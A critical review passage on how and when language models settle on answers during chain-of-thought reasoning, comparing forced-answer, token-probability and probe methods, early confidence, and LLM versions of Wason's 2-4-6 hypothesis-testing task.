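In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a more gradual process. They cut traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at 10% intervals and recorded the probability of each option on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Average accuracy and the probability of the eventual answer mostly rose throughout the trace, and accuracy rose fastest in the last 40%.

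The two findings are compatible. If ten traces each jump once from 0 to 1, at evenly spaced points, their average rises in a straight line. Ballon and colleagues' averages therefore can't show whether individual models settle suddenly. Cutting the traces at every tenth of their length would also blur a jump that took one sentence.

Their experiment does give better evidence on why the reasoning text has any influence. A full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points compared with no reasoning. The researchers then replaced it with other text of the same length:

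| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| The original trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |

Most of the gain therefore came from what the trace said about the question, not from its length or style. This is the effect of a whole stretch of text, whereas Scalena and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each sentence.

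### Differences between models and tasks

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the settling point depends mainly on the model family. Across their four tests of maths, logic and science, gemma-4-26B often reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. Datta and colleagues, however, found large differences between tasks. Qwen3-4B almost never changed its choice of tool but changed its answer on about three-quarters of the maths problems.

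Much of this disagreement probably comes from which traces each team counted. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed many of the traces in which the answer never changed, which are the ones that distinguish tool choice from maths. Their four tests also all require long reasoning. The model family may well matter more for such problems, but a wider range of tasks would bring back the differences that Datta and colleagues found.

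The figures for gemma also exclude traces in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 might. Scalena and colleagues had to discard these traces because they tracked only the first token of each answer. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, this affected more than half of gemma's traces.

Ballon and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, models changed their answers less and less often as the trace went on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate stayed about level for most of the trace. Reasoning also turned a right answer into a wrong one on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro.

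### Why the settling point is clear only afterwards

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, set a stricter condition for settling. The answer must be ahead by a set margin, and the model must not favour another answer later. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it fill in a five-line template that ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". After each token, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with each verdict. The difference is

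$$\delta_t=\log P_t(\text{yes})-\log P_t(\text{no})$$

A positive $\delta_t$ favours yes and a negative one favours no. Let $a_t$ be the favoured answer after token $t$, $a^*$ the answer the model eventually gives, and $T$ the token at which the verdict appears. The model commits at

$$\tau=\min\{\,t<T:\ a_t=a^*,\ |\delta_t|\geq 2,\ a_s=a^*\ \text{for all } t\leq s<T\,\}$$

A margin of 2 means that the favoured answer has about 88% of the probability that the two answers share.

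By this definition, the model committed to its answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after about 37 to 54 tokens. In a repeat with more tightly controlled formats, the lead shrank to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. A short lead may not mean much, because in the main template the model writes whether the sum is even or odd on the line before the verdict, which more or less gives the answer.

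We can apply this definition only after the model has finished writing, because it depends on the final answer and on every later value of $\delta$. In the pen trace, the model has favoured $12 three times in a row by the end of sentence 2, and the log-odds of $12 over $16 are $\log(0.92/0.06)\approx2.7$. An observer would have good reason to think the model had settled on $12, and only sentence 3 shows that it hadn't.

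Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that uses only the information available so far. It stops the model as soon as the margin reaches 2 and the last three available readings favour the same answer. The rule fired in every trace, but in the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the answer favoured at that point matched the model's eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time. In a fourth task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, it matched 95% of the time.

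The timing explains much of the failure. In the main even-or-odd task, the verdict appeared at token 43.1 on average and the rule fired 42.9 tokens earlier, so the rule usually stopped the model at the very start, before it had added anything up. The model's first leaning on whether a sum was even predicted its eventual answer no better than chance. The rule fired almost as early in the comparison task, but there the model usually kept its first leaning, perhaps because the larger of two sums is often obvious at a glance.

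Zhang and colleagues found better rules by tuning the margin and the number of matching readings on some traces from the stricter repeat. They also added a minimum position in the response before the rule could fire. On 19 to 29 new traces per task, these rules predicted the eventual answer 90% to 100% of the time. The minimum ranged from 35% to 75% of the way through the response. That position is easy to judge in a five-line template but not in an open-ended chain of thought, whose length isn't known in advance.

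Probes can also work during open-ended reasoning, though they make serious mistakes. Scalena and colleagues trained one to classify, from the hidden states, whether the model had no clear answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On the maths set that supplied the training data, stopping after five "final" readings in a row preserved 98% of gpt-oss-20b's full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On logic puzzles, stopping at the probe's signal saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. For gemma on the maths set, the probe saved 55% of the tokens, but it signalled a final answer too early in 16% of the traces and never signalled one in 25%.

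### What each method needs and what it can distort

Forcing answers requires the least access to the model. A researcher must be able to cut the chain of thought and have the model continue from the cut, but doesn't need to see inside the model. A company can prevent this by hiding the reasoning or not letting users edit it. The method is also slow, since a trace of 200 sentences requires 201 forced answers.

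Measuring token probabilities requires a model that reports them and a list of possible answers in the wordings the model might use. When Zhang and colleagues scored only the words for yes and no instead of the whole verdict line, the favoured answer changed at up to 11% of the points they checked.

Probes require access to the hidden states, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. Once trained, they are fast enough to run while the model writes. But Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on labels from forced answers, as did Datta and colleagues, so any errors in those labels can carry over to the probes. Probes may also fail when the prompt changes. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on one prompt wording predicted $\delta$ on new problems with a correlation of 0.95, but a probe trained on other versions of the task reached only 0.44 on that wording.

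Forcing an answer can also make a model appear to settle earlier than it did, because a model can give an answer when prompted without having settled on it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their added ending pushes the model to answer when it might otherwise have continued deliberating. The forced answers come from copies of the trace, so they can't affect the original reasoning.

Scoring token probabilities has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose that, midway through a calculation, the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing "Verdict: yes" next and a one-in-ten-million chance of writing "Verdict: no". It is almost certain to continue calculating, but $\delta=\log 10\approx2.3$, which exceeds the margin of 2. This may be why the simple rule fired so early.

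Sometimes the required format affects the answer. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B wrote a formatting command that puts an answer in a box. When Ballon and colleagues then required a single letter, the model tended to answer "A", and its measured accuracy fell sharply between the 90% cut and the full trace. Their general results held when they changed the wording that ended the reasoning, so most of the pattern doesn't depend on one phrase.

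Ballon and colleagues also compared answering immediately with continuing to reason. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first 20% of a trace on GPQA Diamond, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% of the time if it could continue reasoning. Given the first 80%, the ranges were 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%. Further reasoning could therefore correct many of the wrong answers that an early exit would have recorded, but fewer when the second model was given more of the trace.

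## Whether settling early causes wrong answers

A model may settle on its answer early in its reasoning because the problem is easy for it, in which case the rest of the text is checking or padding. It may also settle early on a guess and then generate reasoning to support it. Early-exit tests, which cut the reasoning short and record the model's answer at that point, can't distinguish these cases, because in both the answer stops changing well before the end.

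Models seem to settle on some answers early because the questions are easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b while the models were still reasoning. On easy recall questions from MMLU, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the models seemed to do more of the work while reasoning. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. We would expect similar accuracy if the questions were easy, but also if the models had guessed and were never going to reconsider, because stopping them would not change their answers.

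Wrong answers can also settle early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint of the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead, at 0.285 to 0.268, but the wrong one overtook it within the first quarter. The early reasoning therefore seems to have caused some of these errors, rather than justifying a guess the model had already made. The 33.8% is hard to interpret without the same figure for right answers, which may settle early just as often.

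*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, though it tested only one model on one question about whether to walk or drive. The right answer was to drive, but the model said to walk in 194 of its 204 definite answers. Letting it reason made no difference with three of the five prompts and reduced wrong answers only from 100% to 85% with the other two.

Many errors have causes other than settling early. *ARBOR* (2026) found an infeasible step in the reasoning that led to about three-quarters of the wrong answers in long reasoning traces. The causes of the rest included misread clues, plans that stopped short of the goal, and answers that contradicted the model's own working.

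Researchers can test whether settling early causes errors by comparing traces that settle early and late on equally difficult questions, by changing the early steps to see whether the final answer changes, or by training a model to settle later to see whether it makes fewer mistakes. These experiments test different claims. Comparing traces could show that early settling accompanies mistakes without showing that it causes them, and training a model to settle later could reduce mistakes for an unrelated reason.

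### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, forced the model to answer at eleven evenly spaced points in each reasoning trace, from 0% to 100% of its length. They measured confidence at each point as the share of forced answers that matched the model's own final answer. They calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between confidence and position, which is 1 if confidence rises at every point and near 0 if it has no trend. They called a trace prematurely confident if $\rho<0.4$ and progressively confident otherwise.

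They applied this to two 32-billion-parameter models and had another model, o3-mini, check each trace for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The table shows the average number of flaws per trace.

| Test | Prematurely confident | Progressively confident |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
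| MuSR (long stories with clues) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Prematurely confident traces had more flaws than the others. They should have had fewer if early confidence only meant that a question was easy. Among CSQA traces that ended in a right answer, o3-mini still found a flaw in 10.0% of the prematurely confident ones and 4.8% of the others. On GPQA and MuSR, however, the overall differences were small.

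The cutoff also doesn't separate early from late settling very well. Suppose the forced answers match the final one 10% of the time before any reasoning and 100% of the time at every later point. The model has settled within the first tenth of the trace, but $\rho$ is 0.5, so the trace counts as progressively confident. If the model wavers until the end, the trace can still have a low $\rho$ and count as prematurely confident.

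The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In one clear case, a model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it, and then answered "go to jail". The example that Gai and colleagues use to connect this flaw with early confidence is less convincing. The question was which ideas a man called James might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour the "control model" and answered "manual". If James would favour the control model, it makes sense to pick something else, but Gai and colleagues treat the answer as a contradiction.

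### Predicting failure from the first few hundred tokens

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for early commitment without forcing any answers. They measured how uncertain a model was about each token it wrote, for example by how much more likely the top choice was than the second. A simple classifier then predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, using measurements from either the whole trace or only its first 128 to 2,048 tokens.

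Thoria and colleagues scored the predictions with PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the failures with fewer false alarms. They compared the two versions by calculating

$$\Delta(T)=\text{PR-AUC}(\text{first }T\text{ tokens})-\text{PR-AUC}(\text{whole trace})$$

If $\Delta(T)$ is positive for some early stretch, meaning that stretch predicts better than the whole trace, the paper calls the failures committed, on the theory that the model has settled on a wrong path and the later tokens add only noise. If the whole trace always predicts best, it calls the failures persistent uncertainty. For Gemma4-31B on a set of coding problems, the first 256 tokens scored 0.430 and the whole trace 0.374.

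They report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test, including all 14 with committed failures and six of the nine with persistent uncertainty. But the predictions were almost certain to hold for the 14, because a combination counted as committed only if an early stretch had done better than the whole trace. Choosing the best of several stretches also makes a positive difference likely by chance. In the three exceptions, $\Delta$ was only about 0.002 above zero. The early stretch's average advantage in the committed group was 0.013, and most of the confidence intervals for individual combinations included zero.

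Even a large advantage would not show that the model had settled on an answer. The classifier compares different questions, so it may just detect hard ones, which could produce hesitant text from the first sentence. Half of the measurements are also averages over the tokens so far, so a long stretch of routine text can dilute an early sign of trouble whether or not the model has settled.

The theory does make a prediction that is easier to test. A model committed to a wrong answer should repeat it on later attempts, so agreement between attempts would be a poor sign of correctness, and adding the uncertainty measurements should help more. Thoria and colleagues ran three models 15 times on each GPQA Diamond question. Adding the measurements improved the prediction of correctness by 0.026 for the model with committed failures, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two with persistent uncertainty.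 The theory suggests the opposite order, although there were too few failures to be sure of any of these gains.

### Changing the early steps

Researchers can hold difficulty fixed by giving a model different beginnings for the same question. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) had models continue from the first 15% of the tokens in earlier attempts. Beginnings from wrong attempts lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, and beginnings from right attempts raised it by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad beginning, to encourage the model to reconsider, did not restore accuracy.

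This is good evidence that early text affects the final answer. It doesn't show that the model had already settled on an answer, because a bad beginning may contain a misreading or an arithmetic slip that the model carries forward. Even an opening without a mistake can affect the answer. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), starting with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could greatly change the structure, length and accuracy of what followed.

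In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each of a set of competition maths problems 64 times. They also forced an answer after the first step of each attempt, which they usually took to end where the model wrote "Alternatively" or a similar phrase. Final answers were about 40% less accurate when this early answer was wrong. The drop was 43% on the hardest third of the accuracy scale and 33% on the easiest, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it. But problems within each third still differ in difficulty, and a first step that runs until the model changes its approach may contain a whole attempt at a solution.

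They also altered the first step. They took the conclusion of a correct attempt, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model received this text as its first step, followed by "Alternatively". The table shows the model's accuracy when the text contained the original number and when it contained the altered one.

| Model | Correct number (%) | Altered number (%) | Gap (points) |
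|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 78.7 | 21.3 |

One wrong number clearly caused many wrong answers. But the inserted text was a nearly finished solution, which a model has more reason to rely on than a tentative first thought. The scores with the correct number are also high partly because the text still contained the right answer. The table has no scores for the same questions with nothing inserted, so it can't show how much of each gap comes from the altered number lowering scores rather than the correct one raising them. The three largest models recovered from the altered number about three-quarters of the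 time or more.

Liao and colleagues used the first step to save computation. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample 64 attempts and take the most frequent answer. They generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, had a separate model score them, and finished only the best 16. This used 27% to 29% as many tokens as 64 full attempts and changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.1 percentage points across six models. Most of the saving came from finishing fewer attempts, since 16 ordinary attempts used 25% of the tokens. Choosing the best openings raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over those 16 ordinary attempts. The first 512 tokens evidently contain some information about whether an attempt will succeed, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they cause the success.

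Models can recover from a bad beginning with outside help. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), several attempts ran in parallel and shared their reasoning. This narrowed the accuracy gap due to bad beginnings from 19.88 to 7.81 for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removes the text from the suspected mistake onwards and has the model try again. In one geometry problem, the model had wrongly assumed that a polygon's corners lay on a circle, and deleting the assumption let it try another approach. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from failed beginnings so that they learn to recover without such help.

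### Training models to settle later

Gai and colleagues turned their measure into a training method, which they call progressive confidence shaping. In the reinforcement learning they started from, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt has an advantage $A$, which says how much better it did than the model's other attempts. Gai and colleagues adjust this to

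$$\tilde A=A-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k c_k,\qquad w=(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment and $c_k$ is the share of forced answers that are *right* at the $k$-th of six evenly spaced points. If $c$ rises through 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the sum is −0.69 and the attempt gains $0.69\eta$. If the forced answers are right from the start, the sum is zero. It is also zero if they are never right. An attempt that finds the right answer midway and then abandons it can gain a bonus, so the method rewards partial progress as well as late settling.

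The largest improvement came on a difficult version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as $467+524-55=936$. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1% of the problems at the first attempt after ordinary training and 61.1% with the adjustment, a gain of 42 points. The gain was still 24 points when Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to attempts that ended in a right answer, which removed the credit for partial progress in failed attempts.

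The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because ordinary training had gone badly. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the ordinary model solved only 24.0%, so it was apparently repeating much the same attempt. The adjusted model solved 81.2%. In related Countdown experiments, ordinary training sometimes produced models that skipped the reasoning and wrote only an equation. An attempt with no reasoning has no rise in confidence and earns no bonus, so the adjustment may have helped simply by keeping the model calculating. That would support the view that guessing is harmful on a task that requires calculation, but it would be weaker evidence about models that already reason at length.

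The share of traces with flaws fell 48 points, from 93.5% to 45.5%. But any trace with a wrong final equation counted as flawed, and wrong answers fell by 42 points, so most of this drop reflects the gain in accuracy. Among traces with right answers, the share with flaws fell from 23.5% to 9.2%, which is better evidence that the reasoning improved.

Gains on other tasks were smaller. On an easier version of Countdown, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4%. On science questions, three models gained 2.9 to 5.8 points. With 64 attempts per problem, a small maths model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, up from 11. It also solved 5 of 30 problems from another competition, up from 3, but the researchers had used that competition to choose which version of the model to test.

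### Whether larger models settle earlier

Gai and colleagues also conclude that premature confidence grows with model size. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, before any reinforcement learning. The share of prematurely confident traces rose with each increase in size, both overall and among traces that reached the right answer.

However, all three models answered the same questions, and a larger model can probably answer more of them correctly without reasoning. If so, its early confidence would be justified more often, and the pattern would appear even if larger models were no more likely to guess. Looking only at right answers doesn't remove this difference. A fairer test would give each model questions that were equally hard for it.

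After reinforcement learning, the scores again rose with model size, from −0.033 to −0.012 to +0.031 on the science questions. They also rose on maths problems, but the middle model came from a different family than the other two. Gai and colleagues argue from these scores that larger models benefit more from their method, but the middle model gained the least on the science questions (4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points, from the smallest model to the largest). None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the larger models were mostly better at recovering from an altered first step.

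A separate problem with the claim that premature confidence grows with difficulty is that failed attempts can also raise the score used to measure it. After ordinary training, the average score was −0.276 on the easier Countdown problems and −0.018 on the harder ones, where a higher score is supposed to mean more premature confidence. But an attempt whose forced answers are never right scores zero, the same as one whose forced answers are right from the start. The lowest possible score for a single attempt is −0.9, and only 19.1% of attempts on the harder problems succeeded. Even if every successful attempt had scored −0.9, the average could not have been much below −0.17 unless many failed attempts had passed through the right answer. The average on the harder problems is therefore close to zero partly because the model usually failed.

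### Stable behaviour and correct answers

Mehta and Datta's agent experiments cast some doubt on the idea that settling is itself the problem. They measured how similar an agent's hidden states were across repeated runs, which they call representational commitment. This similarity had a correlation of −0.35 with variation in run length, but overlap in the text the runs retrieved predicted the variation better (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, hidden-state similarity predicted almost none of the variation. The original correlation also appeared only on easy questions (−0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard ones).

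The hidden states also did not distinguish a correct agent from one that was consistently wrong, and checking whether ten runs agree would not distinguish them either. This evidence may be weaker than it looks because of how the answers were graded. In the main experiment, 23 of the 100 questions were wrong in every run. In a later experiment with corrected answer matching, the standard agent averaged 92.3%, which would be impossible if 23 questions were always wrong. Some answers in the "confidently wrong" group may therefore have been right.

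That later experiment tested whether pushing an agent to commit would do harm. At the third step, Mehta and Datta added an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, a neutral passage of the same length, or nothing. The instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with the neutral passage and by 15% compared with adding nothing, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral passage and 92.3% with neither, and the difference between the first two was not significant.

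The agent could thus become more consistent without a measurable change in accuracy. But the instruction was about a strategy, not an answer, and the agent was already consistently right on 89 of the 100 questions. It remained so on 88 of those 89 afterwards. Pushing it to commit might do more damage on questions where its first idea is usually wrong.

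## Testing a hypothesis only where it is expected to hold

Most of the models in these experiments reasoned from evidence that someone else had selected. A system that gathers its own evidence can also go wrong by testing its hypothesis only on cases where it expects the hypothesis to hold. It may then make dozens of correct predictions from a wrong rule. Wason's 2-4-6 task shows this in people, and researchers have adapted it for language models.

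### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

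Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries three triples.

| Triple | Answer the guess predicts | Actual answer | Effect on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | None |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | Refutes it |

The first triple is a positive test, meaning a case that the current hypothesis says will fit the rule. The other two are negative tests, which the hypothesis says will not fit. Both the guess $H$ and the true rule $R$ make a "yes" to 8-10-12 certain, so by Bayes' rule the answer can't change the odds between them:

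$$\frac{P(H\mid\text{yes})}{P(R\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{1\times P(H)}{1\times P(R)}$$

A hundred more triples like 8-10-12 would not change the odds. That triple does rule out some other hypotheses, such as "numbers that add up to 12", which one of Wason's students announced, but it can't show this player that the guess is wrong. Neither can 6-4-2, even though it is a negative test, because only a "yes" to a triple outside the guess can show that the guess is too narrow.

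Six of the students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave a version of the task to language models, reports that 21 of the students had found the rule by the end. The 22 who were wrong had written an average of 3.7 triples before their first announcement, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had written no triples that conflicted with their stated reasons. In 18 cases, the reason for the first triple reappeared in the rule they announced.

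Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that were incompatible with a student's reasons to those that were compatible. It averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Wason compared each reason with every triple the student wrote from then on, and later triples may conflict with a reason the student has abandoned. The ratio, usually taken as a measure of negative testing, therefore also rises when a student changes hypothesis. A student who moved from "going up by two" to "increasing order" would tend to score higher just for changing to the right rule.

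### What each kind of test can refute

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better described as a positive test strategy, a general tendency to test cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes". They also showed that whether positive tests can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table gives the possible relations, with "increasing order" as the true rule.

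| Relation of guess to rule | Example of a guess | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Each number is larger than the last | No | No |
| Too narrow | Even numbers going up by two | No | Yes (1-2-3) |
| Too broad | Three different numbers | Yes (6-4-2) | No |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes (6-4-2) | Yes (1-2-3) |
| No overlap | Decreasing order | Yes (6-4-2) | Yes (1-2-3) |

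A guess with no overlap should never survive the opening example, because 2-4-6 fits the rule and contradicts the guess.

For a case $x$ picked at random from those inside or outside the guess, the chances of refuting it are

$$P(x\notin R\mid x\in H)\ \text{ for a positive test},\qquad P(x\in R\mid x\notin H)\ \text{ for a negative test}$$

Positive tests are more likely to refute a wrong guess when the thing sought is rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 kinds of mushroom in a region are poisonous, and a forager guesses that the poisonous ones are the 10 with red caps. Only five of the red ones are poisonous, and so are five of the others. Testing a red mushroom has a 50% chance of refuting the guess, while testing one of the other 990 has a 0.5% chance. In the 2-4-6 task, negative tests are more useful. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order, which three different numbers in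 random order have a one-in-six chance of satisfying. Even a negative test chosen at random could therefore easily refute "even numbers going up by two", while a positive test never could.

Starting with positive tests is not a sign of bias, because a player doesn't know at first whether a guess is too narrow or too broad. It is more reasonable to call it bias if the player continues with them after the answers suggest that the guess is too narrow. A player who has heard only "yes" and then learns that the announced rule is wrong has good reason to test triples outside it. Yet in Wason's experiment, more than half of the next triples students tried after a wrong announcement still fitted the rejected rule. Wason acknowledged that some of these students may have been testing another feature, such as the order of the numbers.

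Whether a test counts as positive or negative also depends on which hypothesis the experimenter records. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later study of people, notes that players can solve the task using other rational strategies, without deliberately trying to disconfirm a hypothesis. A player considering both "going up by two" and "increasing order" could write 1-2-3 as a positive test of the second idea, but an experimenter who had recorded only the first would count it as a negative test.

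### Language models on the number task

Jhaveri and colleagues replaced Wason's single rule with 16 rules and gave five starting triples for each, for a total of 80 test episodes. Each triple fitted four of the rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. It was then told whether the triple fitted the rule, but not whether its guess was right. An episode counted as a success if any guess matched the rule, even if the model later abandoned that guess.

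The researchers also tried two prompts based on methods developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In Dual-Goal, they asked it to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which don't. The answer to each test was then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

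Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models, but three of them are Qwen3 models that ran both with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before each reply. The table shows how often each succeeded. The last column gives the share of positive tests with the basic prompt, calculated as $1/(1+r)$ from the reported ratio $r$ of negative to positive tests.

| Model | Basic prompt (%) | Think-in-Opposites (%) | Dual-Goal (%) | Positive tests, basic prompt (%) |
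|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 29 | 13 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 36 | 10 | 67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 38 | 20 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 16 | 14 | 80 |
| **With thinking** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 40 | 87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 48 | 58 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 60 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35 | 46 | 50 | 76 |
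| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 78 | 60 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the average over both prompts for the six models with thinking. For all eleven models, the average rose only from 32% to 39%. Dual-Goal lowered success for three of the five models without thinking, most sharply for Qwen3-32B. Think-in-Opposites raised it for every model except Qwen3-8B without thinking, which stayed at 6%.

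Thinking raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models, even though it made them more likely to test cases that fit their current hypothesis. They seem to have made better use of the test results. Without thinking, 14% of their first guesses, made before any test, were right, and their success rate rose to only 20% by the end of the episodes. With thinking, it rose from 12% to 32%. With the basic prompt, all of GPT-4o's successes were first guesses, so testing did not improve its success rate.

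Positive tests may also have been more useful here than in Wason's version. Among the whole numbers from −99 to 100, about one triple in 11,000 consists only of cubes, while seven in eight contain an odd number. With a rule as narrow as the first, a model could easily guess too broadly, and a positive test could then refute the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but treat their own rules as generally broad. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) point out in *FALSIFYBENCH* that Jhaveri and colleagues did not track how each guess related to the rule.

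### Whether negative testing explains the improvement

Across models and prompts, success was more common when the ratio of negative to positive tests was higher. But a prompt can also help in other ways. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

The results for different kinds of rule support the same conclusion. On rules about signs, such as "all negative", Dual-Goal raised the average success of the six thinking models from 14% to 72%. On rules about number properties, such as primes and cubes, it lowered success from 65% to 57%. The results by kind of rule don't exactly match the overall results, but the discrepancy is too small to explain the improvement on signs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on the sign rules rose from 40% to 93%, with almost no change in its ratio. Having to describe the triples that break the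 rule may have helped it include signs in its hypotheses.

In a smaller experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave a list of 12 possible rules to the three Qwen3 models with thinking, told them that the rules were equally likely, and allowed five guesses and four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests. Success rose from 69% to 78% for the smallest model and from 77% to 79% for the largest, and stayed at 79% for the middle one. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task had become too simple for the strategy to make much difference.

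The models still failed about a fifth of the time, although four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations, which is in principle enough to tell 12 rules apart. When the remaining rules are equally likely, the best test is one that would get a "yes" under about half of them. That test may be a positive or a negative test of the current guess, so running more negative tests doesn't necessarily make the tests more informative.

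### Training models to test opposites

Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models to test opposites without a special prompt. They recorded the tests a model produced with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, along with its reasoning for them, and then trained a model to produce the same text when given only the basic prompt.

After training on its own recorded tests, Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% on rules that were not in the training data. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When the smaller model learned from the larger model's tests, it reached 59%. However, it reached 44% after learning from tests the larger model chose under the basic prompt, with no significant increase in negative testing. At least half of its gain from 21% to 59% may therefore have come from imitating a stronger model.

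The new rules also closely resembled the old ones. The training set had "ascending", "all even" and "all end with 6", and the test set had "descending", "all odd" and "all end with 1". The models may have learned what sort of rule to expect as well as how to test for it.

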